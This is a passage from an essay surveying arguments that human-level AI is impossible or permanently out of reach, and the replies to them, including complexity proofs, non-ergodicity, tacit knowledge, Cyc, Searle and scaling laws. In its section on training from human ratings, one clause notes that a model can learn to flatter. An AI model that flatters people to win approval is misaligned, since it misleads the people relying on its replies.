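van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept almost everything that Lucas denied. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They even allow that this program runs quickly. Their claim is that finding it by machine learning is intractable.

They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation $s$ and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and must find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that satisfies

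$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \;\geq\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set that humans might show in situation $s$, and $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance of guessing a human-like behaviour. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, a guess succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which can be very small as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The method also doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they made its requirements this weak because a proof that even this is too hard would apply all the more to real engineers.

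A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size $n$, such as $n^2$. With $n=100$, that is 10,000 steps. If the steps grow like $2^n$ instead, a problem of that size takes about $10^{30}$ steps, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each with a string of $n$ bits and one extra bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the extra bit perfectly from the string, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver knows in advance that one of these is true and must decide which. The two cases are very different, but Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that telling them apart is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts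 believe have none.

Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Feed it pairs from the puzzle, treating each string as a situation and each final bit as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh pairs and count the correct answers.
4. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
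5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast. If no fast procedure for the puzzle exists, Ingenia's method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds it very human-like has not tested it hard enough. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

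Guerzhoy's rebuttal, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, concerns the second step. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's pairs are not human behaviour and can come from almost any source. A method that learns well from people might fail on them completely, in which case it would not solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction. The appendix to the original paper closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof then works, but it rules out only a method that can learn every pattern that some fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method is likely to do that.

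Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. To show why this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also show that learning a task as trivial as sorting pictures into bright and dark ones is intractable. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle unsolvable because its general class is hard, when many puzzles in that class are easy.

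This seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The journal that published the theorem also published the rebuttal, in 2026, and van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. The closest they have come is van Rooij's point on social media, also implied by the paper, that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can generate examples quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little, since it still allows, for example, the output of cryptographic functions, which is designed to look random. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest continue to accuse AI researchers of mistaking their products for theories of cognition, or even for minds, a complaint that could be fair whether or not the theorem is sound.

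One might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results nobody can predict from examples. But learning may become much easier if the training data include the written steps. Without them, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key, which no human onlooker could do either. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn them easily because their layout suits how pictures are built from nearby parts, and some other design might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a design exists, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

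Even a repaired theorem would cover only one route to human-level AI, because Ingenia has only examples of what people do and must produce the sort of thing people would do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself, without any human games, and developers now train language models by rewarding correct proofs and working code, whether or not a person would have written them. Brain emulation would rely on measurements of neurons, which Ingenia doesn't have.

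Guerzhoy also asks how evolution produced beings with human-level language if doing so is intractable. He sees two possible answers for someone who believes that people arose by ordinary physical processes. Either evolution had exponentially good luck, or P = NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts doubt that P = NP, but he finds it easier to accept than the luck. A less drastic answer is that the task was never intractable. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and it does not determine how much is needed at any particular size. Human brains have a particular size, and van Rooij and colleagues do not calculate how much computation it would take to match one.

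### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith defend the strongest claim, that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence. They argued for it in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 and again in 2025, and defended it against critics in an October 2026 essay. They are materialists, so they do not assume that the mind has a non-physical part. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being.

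They define a complex system as one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on its context and evolves, so that even the range of states it can be in keeps changing. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, and they argue that such systems are not ergodic.

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time,

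$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X],$$

where the left side is the average over time for one case and the right side is the average over all possible cases. Dice are ergodic. One person who rolls a die a thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will a thousand people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if a coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Averaged over many gamblers, the factor per round is

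$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05,$$

so the group's average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who plays on and on will see about as many heads as tails, and the typical factor per round is

$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}=\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%. Suppose each gambler starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected wealth is then about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of the gamblers come out ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average. Anyone who used the group's average to predict what would happen to one gambler would usually be badly wrong.

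Machine learning also relies on an average, the average error on its training examples. That average is a good guide to later performance only if there is no distribution shift, meaning that new data resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in a non-ergodic world there is always distribution shift. People keep changing what they mean and want, and conversations create new contexts, so the past is never an adequate sample of the future. On their view, however well a system does in training, its developers have no guarantee about what it will do next.

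The gamble gives the argument little support. It is not ergodic, but a one-line model gives the right odds for every gambler, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be modeled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say the gamble is far more regular than real complex systems, which in their view have no recurrent patterns for a model to capture. Their argument depends most on this claim, which is hard to believe without qualification. Human speech is full of recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as partial models that capture mostly correct syntax.

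Having no guarantee of success is also different from being certain to fail. A newly qualified doctor has learned from past patients and has no guarantee of success with the next one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that human brains can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. But if a physical brain can do this, the question is whether people can build something else that does the same.

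### Two replies that Landgrebe and Smith reject

One common reply appeals to a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, over a bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units. The network computes

$$g(x)=C\,\sigma(Ax+b),$$

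where $A$, $b$ and $C$ contain the adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve that the network applies to each unit. Each unit contributes a small bend or step, and with enough of them the network can trace any smooth shape. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, then some network can represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. First, the theorem shows that suitable numbers exist but not that training will find them. Second, it covers only a limited range of inputs, whereas people keep encountering inputs outside any range fixed beforehand. Third, it assumes a stable function to approximate, and they deny that human behaviour follows one. The first objection is correct, and Guerzhoy accepts it too, which is why he classes so many sceptical arguments as being about learning. The third is weaker, because although a person's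 behaviour depends on their history as well as their present situation, a function can take that history as part of its input. Language models already do this in a limited way when they take the whole conversation as input for each new word.

The other reply comes from physics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing proposed what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, that an idealised computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer can simulate the brain. Chalmers's case for brain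 emulation relies on a related idea.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that in any case it only helps someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that would mean measuring the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information, and nobody could do that. Landgrebe and Smith add that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

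They are right that the principle doesn't show anyone how to build a brain. But their reply concedes that the brain's dynamics would be computable if people knew them, so "impossible" here means that the necessary knowledge is out of reach. Brain emulation also doesn't require the state of every particle, unless nothing can be left out, and the working models of fly feeding and grooming leave out nearly everything. The point about a single course of events supports the other side, because one person's life is also a single course of events, and people can't predict an open environment either. A simulation that coped as well as that person would be human-level AI.

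### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). Most of his reply applies equally to the later essay. He points out that "cannot" might mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully, or that no method for doing so could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but mostly offer evidence for the first.

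Landgrebe and Smith compare their result with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that assuming such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. In their book, they admit that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. They add that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems rejects the idea that such systems can never be understood.

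Rapaport's other objection would hold even if complex systems really were beyond mathematics. The book's argument depends on the premise that the only way to build a machine as intelligent as a human is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport distinguishes copying what a system does from copying how it does it. For example, two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. AI only needs to copy what the human system does, and the copy need not be exact, because people vary and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

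Many machines work without a model of the biological system whose job they do. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remarked in 1977 that people still didn't understand feathers but could fly. Engineers in general don't wait for complete models either. Landgrebe and Smith classify steam engines and computers as complex systems, yet people build both. They also say that nobody can calculate turbulent flow exactly, but aircraft fly through turbulence every day because their designers know enough about it to leave a margin for error.

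Landgrebe and Smith could reply by basing their argument on the world instead of the brain. A machine that does a person's work has to deal with other people, traffic and weather, which are all complex systems, so it would need adequate models of them. They write in the book that driverless cars need a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport asks why, since human drivers don't have it. The relevant test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a computer may answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun, and Rapaport points out that people do both.

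These replies rest on a point about models that Rapaport takes from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Every model must leave things out, because a creature that attended to every detail would never act. The pilot of a hot-air balloon needs to know how warm air behaves, but knowing the position of each molecule wouldn't help. People get by on partial and often mistaken models of the world, so if acting sensibly in a complex environment required a complete model, they couldn't do it either.

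Landgrebe and Smith also stress that no model can predict how a conversation will go, but people can't do that either. To take part in a conversation, they only have to say something suitable when their turn comes, and usually many different remarks would do. Similarly, a weather model can't give the exact weather on a date three months away, but it can simulate a realistic day for that season. Matching a person's abilities is more like simulating a realistic day than forecasting a particular one.

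These replies defeat the claim of impossibility, but they don't show that any existing method will succeed. Rapaport doubted in 2023 that statistical learning would be enough. He thought language models only appeared to reason and plan, and he hoped engineers would combine them with older programs that work from explicit rules about everyday life. He compares the book's argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket might get there, though he had no working method to offer either. But a proof that human-level AI is impossible would have to rule out every design, including ones nobody has thought of, and Landgrebe and Smith argue mainly against systems that learn from samples of past data.

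## Does human skill need a body, understanding or unwritten knowledge?

An older argument against human-level AI starts from the many skills people can't explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright or noticing that a friend is upset. If a machine can only do what someone has spelled out for it, it can't have these skills. Other critics say that a machine would have to understand what it is doing, or have a living body, to match human skill.

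### Skills that nobody can explain

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) points out that people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the shapes in a lung X-ray, and explanations can't replace that effort.

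Even when a rule exists, knowing it may not help. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve on the side of the fall. Polanyi gives the radius of the curve as proportional to $v^2/\alpha$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ the angle of tilt. With the constant from physics,

$$r \approx \frac{v^2}{g\alpha},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\alpha$ is in radians. At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Nobody learns to ride by working this out. People practise until they can do it, and afterwards they still can't say what they do.

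Polanyi also cites a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then confirmed it.

A computer can use some rules that a cyclist can't, because it can measure the bicycle's tilt and redo the calculation many times a second. Engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. *The Tyranny of Tacit Knowledge* (Fenstermacher, 2005) argues that people's inability to explain what they know doesn't mean that nobody can represent it formally. Tacit knowledge is a problem for people writing rules only when outside observers can't find the rules either.

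### Dreyfus's case against rules

For decades most AI researchers tried to build intelligence out of facts and rules that programmers wrote down. Dreyfus began criticising this approach in 1965. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argues that common sense consists mostly of skills for dealing with things and people, so a list of facts will not capture it. He relies on his brother Stuart's account of how people become experts. A chess beginner follows rules, such as adding up the value of the pieces. A more experienced player notices that the king's side is weak, and a grandmaster sees a good move almost at once. Dreyfus finds no reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, and compares that idea to supposing that people who learned to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

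Dreyfus also argues that a program with millions of facts has to find the few that matter at the moment, and that this search gets slower as facts are added, whereas people usually get faster as they learn more. Rules about relevance only give the program more to search through. He imagines a baseball manager replacing one batter with another who has a lower average overall, a higher one in day games, and a poor record against left-handed pitchers. The computer can keep supplying statistics, but the manager's skill lies in seeing which of them matter that day.

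A program that follows rules can sometimes match an expert without working the way the expert does. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its engineers had largely written by hand. But chess, unlike everyday life, has a short list of rules and a clear goal. Dreyfus's argument is much stronger for everyday life, and the Cyc project tested it there.

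### The attempt to write common sense down

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to record what everybody knows and no encyclopedia mentions, such as that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how the staff took ordinary sentences and looked for what the writer had assumed. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. To understand this, a reader has to know that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads. The staff put each such fact into formal logic, in the most general form that still usually held, such as "animals have heads".

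Cyc could then draw conclusions. Suppose a woman sees her daughter take her first step. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that people are happy when their loved ones achieve something, and that happy people smile. It can conclude that the woman is probably smiling, and list every step of the reasoning. But some everyday rules are wrong in certain contexts, such as heart surgery (Lenat, 1995), so Cyc's staff had to record the context in which each rule applied.

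Denning writes in the book *Turing's Mistake* (2026) that 40 years' work on Cyc produced 25 million entries. Yuxi Liu, in a history of the project quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives about 30 million, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing because an old organisation chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. But Lenat had wanted a machine that would know enough to go on learning by itself from books, and Cyc never reached that point. In the early 1990s he gave the project a 60% chance of success, and in 1995 he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

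Cyc ran into the slow searches that Dreyfus predicted. Its general-purpose reasoner ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team eventually turned it off. They relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem, which often let Cyc build long arguments in seconds. This avoided much of the search problem, but the team still had to supply the common sense by hand.

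Denning concludes that much of what makes people experts cannot be stated as propositions. Cyc is good evidence that writing common sense down is a hopeless way to give it to a machine. But it doesn't quite show that Denning is right, because the missing knowledge may have been possible to state but too vast to write down in full.

### Learning without being told

Polanyi had already described another way to pass on a skill. A teacher shows medical students many X-rays and names what is in them, and the students have to discover for themselves what the teacher can't tell them. They learn the skill but can't put it into words either. A neural network learns in much the same way from X-rays labelled with the right diagnoses, and nobody has to write down how a radiologist reads them. So even if Polanyi and Dreyfus are entirely right about rules, that is no reason to think a learning machine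 will fail.

Dreyfus recognised this in 1992. He welcomed neural networks as support for his view of skill, and wrote that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible. But he thought learning systems faced a different obstacle, because any set of examples fits many patterns and a machine may pick one that no person would. He told the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in a forest but had learned to detect shadows, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one. The story may be a legend, as nobody has traced it to a documented experiment, but networks do make this kind of mistake. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their concerns and structure, and he thought this at least as unlikely as writing common sense down.

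Dreyfus also worried about learning from rewards, which requires a measure of success. Games have an obvious one, and by 1992 a program had taught itself backgammon to the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games. But nobody can write a rule that measures success in dealing with people. He thought people manage without one because their needs and emotions tell them what is appropriate.

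Developers of language models have since found a partial solution, which Denning and B. Scot Rousse describe in a column in Communications of the ACM. People score a large sample of the model's replies. A second network learns to predict their scores, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train the model further. The scorers can recognise a tactful reply without being able to define tact, so the model learns from their tacit judgement through examples. Nobody has to write the rule that Dreyfus thought impossible, although the model can also learn to flatter.

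Language models also learned much of what Cyc's staff had tried to list. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a test made of sentences like the one about the horse and the barn, in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 a language model got about 90% of them right, though some answers could be guessed from word associations. Dreyfus was wrong to expect no substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI in the foreseeable future, but his point about strange generalisations has held up better. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported getting two contradictory answers from ChatGPT: first that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

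### Denning's representation problem

Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on computer memory, thinks that learning machines have the same problem. He calls Turing's assumption that intelligence can exist without a body a mistake. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says machine learning can't capture. Machines can learn something about each from records or practice, but with gaps.

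| Domain | What a machine can learn from | What this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Text, pictures, video | Facts too obvious or too local for anyone to record |
| Dealing with people and surroundings | Conversations, people's ratings of replies | How a relationship develops over years |
| Feelings and perceptions | Descriptions, faces, voices | What it is like to have the feeling |
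| Performance skills | Video, recordings of movement, practice | Touch and force, which cameras don't capture |
| Social and historical culture | Books, letters, online arguments | Communities that write little, and recent changes |

Denning's central argument, which he calls the representation problem, is that a computer can only work on data and instructions that someone has encoded in physical form. He concludes that no computer can have tacit knowledge, because it resists encoding. But a skill can be encoded without being described. A violinist can't put her know-how into a description, but a learning machine can train on a record of what she did, such as the sound and the path of the bow, or practise and hear the result. Training then produces the machine's own encoding in its weights. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a "machine tacit knowledge" that people can't understand.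 If so, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody can state, and the fact that human skills are unstated doesn't put them out of its reach.

In their column, Denning and Rousse make a better argument about language models in particular. They argue that these models are unlikely to acquire knowledge people don't know they have, because the models learn from text and people can't write about such knowledge. But unwritten knowledge affects what people write. Few English speakers could state the rule that makes "a lovely little old house" sound right and "an old little lovely house" sound wrong, yet they nearly always follow it when they write, and language models have learned it. Much of common sense and manners affects writing in a similar way.

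Bodily skills leave far fewer traces in text. Even Lenat and Marcus doubt that English can express how to use a can opener. A machine would have to learn that from video, sensors and its own attempts. Robots' hands are still much clumsier than people's, which fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things people find easy are often the hardest for machines. Collecting enough of the right experience is a serious practical problem, but it would not make the skill impossible to encode. Denning adds that even a robot that could imitate a violinist would not grasp how she feels when she plays. He may be right, but that would not mean the robot couldn't play.

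His claim about culture is harder to judge. He argues that every remark depends on a context that rests on earlier conversations, and so on without end, and that larger language models will not acquire this background. Dreyfus borrows an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where exchanging gifts matters, someone who immediately returns an identical gift is in effect refusing the first one. People who grew up there judge when to give and what to give without thinking, and a skilled person can invent a new kind of gift that everyone recognises as just right.

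Underwood's *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021) treats language models as models of culture because they learn from what a culture has written. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors call them cultural technologies, but deny that they are intelligent agents on the way to human-level AI. Jones, in *Culture machines*, argues that the mathematics behind the models will always make them prone to stereotypes, however diverse their training text. People stereotype other cultures too, so this would prevent human-level AI only if the models continued to do it more than an average adult does. Denning and Rousse raise a stronger objection, that many people's knowledge never gets into writing. A model may know the gift-giving customs in Paris but not those in a village that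 has produced no books. A human stranger might not know the village's customs either, but could stay, make mistakes and learn. To match that person, a machine would need to go on learning in the same way.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can work out what people believe and intend, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reviews the results. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most of the tasks, and did poorly only at recognising a faux pas. Shapira and colleagues found in the same year that models did much worse when the questions were reworded to make them fail. These results suggest that the models had learned a good deal of this tacit social knowledge from text, but applied it less reliably than people do.

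### Does a machine have to understand?

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but by matching shapes and following the rules he passes back answers so good that he seems to be a native speaker. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

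The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He answered that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics replied that his head would then contain a second system that did understand, even if he wasn't aware of it. Others proposed putting the room inside a robot, with cameras and limbs to connect the symbols to things. Searle said the cameras would only send in more symbols. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. But he thought that a thinking machine would need the brain's causal powers, and that a program alone doesn't supply them.

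Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but his thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so it can't show that a machine will fail at anything.

Whether a machine understands and whether it can behave as a person would are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, wrote in Project Syndicate in 2017 that an AI companion for old people would never match an appropriate human response, because its words of sympathy would be meaningless. The words may be meaningless, and offering them to a confused person may be, as she says, an affront to dignity. But researchers can test whether the machine says the right thing at the right moment without settling whether its words mean anything.

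Bender and Koller, the linguists who thought simple sums were beyond GPT-2, also made an argument in 2020 that does lead to a prediction. They claimed that "a system trained only on form" has no way to learn meaning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). Form is the words themselves, and meaning is the link between the words and what a speaker wants to convey. Children learn that link by sharing a world with other people. Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

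Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and it produced nonsense. Later language models give usable advice. They were trained on a great many descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could recover the rough latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of a model trained on text, so a model can learn something about how the world is laid out from words alone. This doesn't prove that the models grasp meaning, but if they don't, then giving good advice about bears doesn't require it. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on form, and accepted that other data, such as pictures, might supply some meaning. Many leading models are now trained on pictures as well as text.

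A lack of understanding would be a reason to expect AI to fail only if some task could not be done without understanding. A critic who believes this has to name such a task. Bender and Koller did, so the performance of later models could count as evidence against their claim, but Searle did not.

### Which abilities are said to need a living body?

Supporters of the embodiment thesis hold that intelligence depends on having a body. Some are concerned with the mind, such as Durt, Froese and Fuchs, who deny in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that language models understand or feel. Others think that a machine without a body would also behave differently, and only their claims bear on human-level AI.

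Dreyfus thinks that people judge which things are alike partly through their bodies, so that a mirror image looks similar to the original. He also thinks that they understand many sentences by imagining what they would feel and do. Lenat collected the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know at once that she wants the dog, and Dreyfus suggests that they know this by imagining themselves in her place, without consulting facts about dogs and windows. In work that Bakshi cites, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue more broadly that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. Dreyfus also thinks that people recognize what matters through hunger, fear and affection, and that these feelings may depend on having a vulnerable living body and being brought up in a culture.

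In a television debate, Dreyfus's opponents brought up Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that moved through the world, and long practice in dealing with people. His reply is fair, because every human has a living body, so no human case can show what a mind could learn without one.

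Language models can provide the missing comparison, because they have no bodies and still get sentences like the one about Mary right. This counts against the claim that a reader needs a body to understand such sentences well enough to answer questions about them. Skills that involve touch and movement may well require a body of some kind, but a robot has one, and engineers can give it sensors for pressure and damage and a reason to keep its battery charged. A defender of embodiment who wants to rule out robots too has to say what a living body contributes to behaviour that sensors, motors and training could not.

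The clearest evidence against the thesis would be a robot that learned a trade such as nursing or plumbing, worked in homes it had never seen, and did as well as a qualified person when something unexpected happened. The test for culture would be whether a machine could join an unfamiliar community, learn its unwritten manners by being corrected, and then choose a new kind of gift that people there thought just right. Anyone who replied that the machine still felt nothing would have given up the claim about behaviour. The thesis would gain support if machines with ample practice and good sensors stopped improving at particular skills, such as calming a frightened child, and if its defenders had named those skills beforehand.

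## Can AI keep improving and never reach human level?

Someone can reject every proof that human-level AI is impossible and still expect that machines will never catch up with people. On this view, AI keeps improving, perhaps for centuries, but ordinary people can always do something it can't.

The view is coherent, because a quantity can rise forever without passing a fixed level. Suppose that the ability of the best AI after $t$ years, as a percentage of an average adult's, is

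$$a(t) = L\left(1-2^{-t/10}\right),$$

with $L=80$. Ability reaches 40% after ten years, 60% after twenty and 77.5% after fifty. It goes on rising after that but never gets past 80%. With $L=300$, a curve of exactly the same shape would pass human ability within six years. So it isn't enough to point out that progress could level off. A doubter also needs a reason why it would level off below human ability.

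There is no obvious reason for AI progress to stop at human ability. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and learn everything in one lifetime, and a machine has none of these restrictions. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and kept improving. But human-level AI has to do everything that an average adult can do, so a limit on any one of those abilities would prevent it.

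AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collects reasons that researchers had given for doubting that current methods, meaning techniques that need no fundamentally new idea, will reach human level. Some thought that training would need more data than anyone could gather, or that systems would fail in the many unlikely situations missing from their training data. Others thought that machine learning could not produce certain abilities, such as working out what causes what or applying the lessons of one task to another. These reasons are enough to cast doubt on a forecast of human-level AI within ten years. But someone who expects machines to fall short for centuries has to believe that methods nobody has invented yet will also fail to overcome such an obstacle.

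### Diminishing returns

One reason to expect a ceiling is that progress keeps getting more expensive. When developers train language models with more computing power, the error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, roughly

$$E(C) = E_\infty + kC^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation and $k$ is a constant. $E_\infty$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can always know what a writer will put next. The rest is the reducible error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted a simpler version of this curve and found an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.05. With that exponent, halving the reducible error takes

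$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

times as much computation. Even cutting it by a tenth takes about eight times as much.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a fit in 2022 that implies an exponent of about 0.15, in which case a hundredfold increase in computation is enough. Even a millionfold increase would take only ten years if developers used four times as much computation each year, or forty if they doubled it every two years, and both are short compared with a few centuries.

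The doubter therefore also has to claim that computing power will stop growing. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), makes this case with a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. The calculation concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Ord found that scaling up this stage by the same factor as developers already had would take a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

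If that is right, developers can't keep improving models for long just by doing more of this kind of training. But that limit applies to one method at one level of efficiency. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a European household uses in a year. The laws of physics evidently allow learning that uses far less energy than today's AI training, so energy will limit AI for centuries only if engineers never get much closer to the brain's efficiency.

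Prediction error is also a poor measure of ability, because it is an average over all words and most words are easy to predict. In a thousand-word solution to a mathematics problem, perhaps ten words contain the steps that matter. A model that learns to get those ten right goes from failing the problem to solving it, but its average error hardly changes. A model can also lower its error without learning to do anything new, for example by imitating the house style of more newspapers. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, at a time when machines still failed at many things that people find easy.

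### Compounding mistakes

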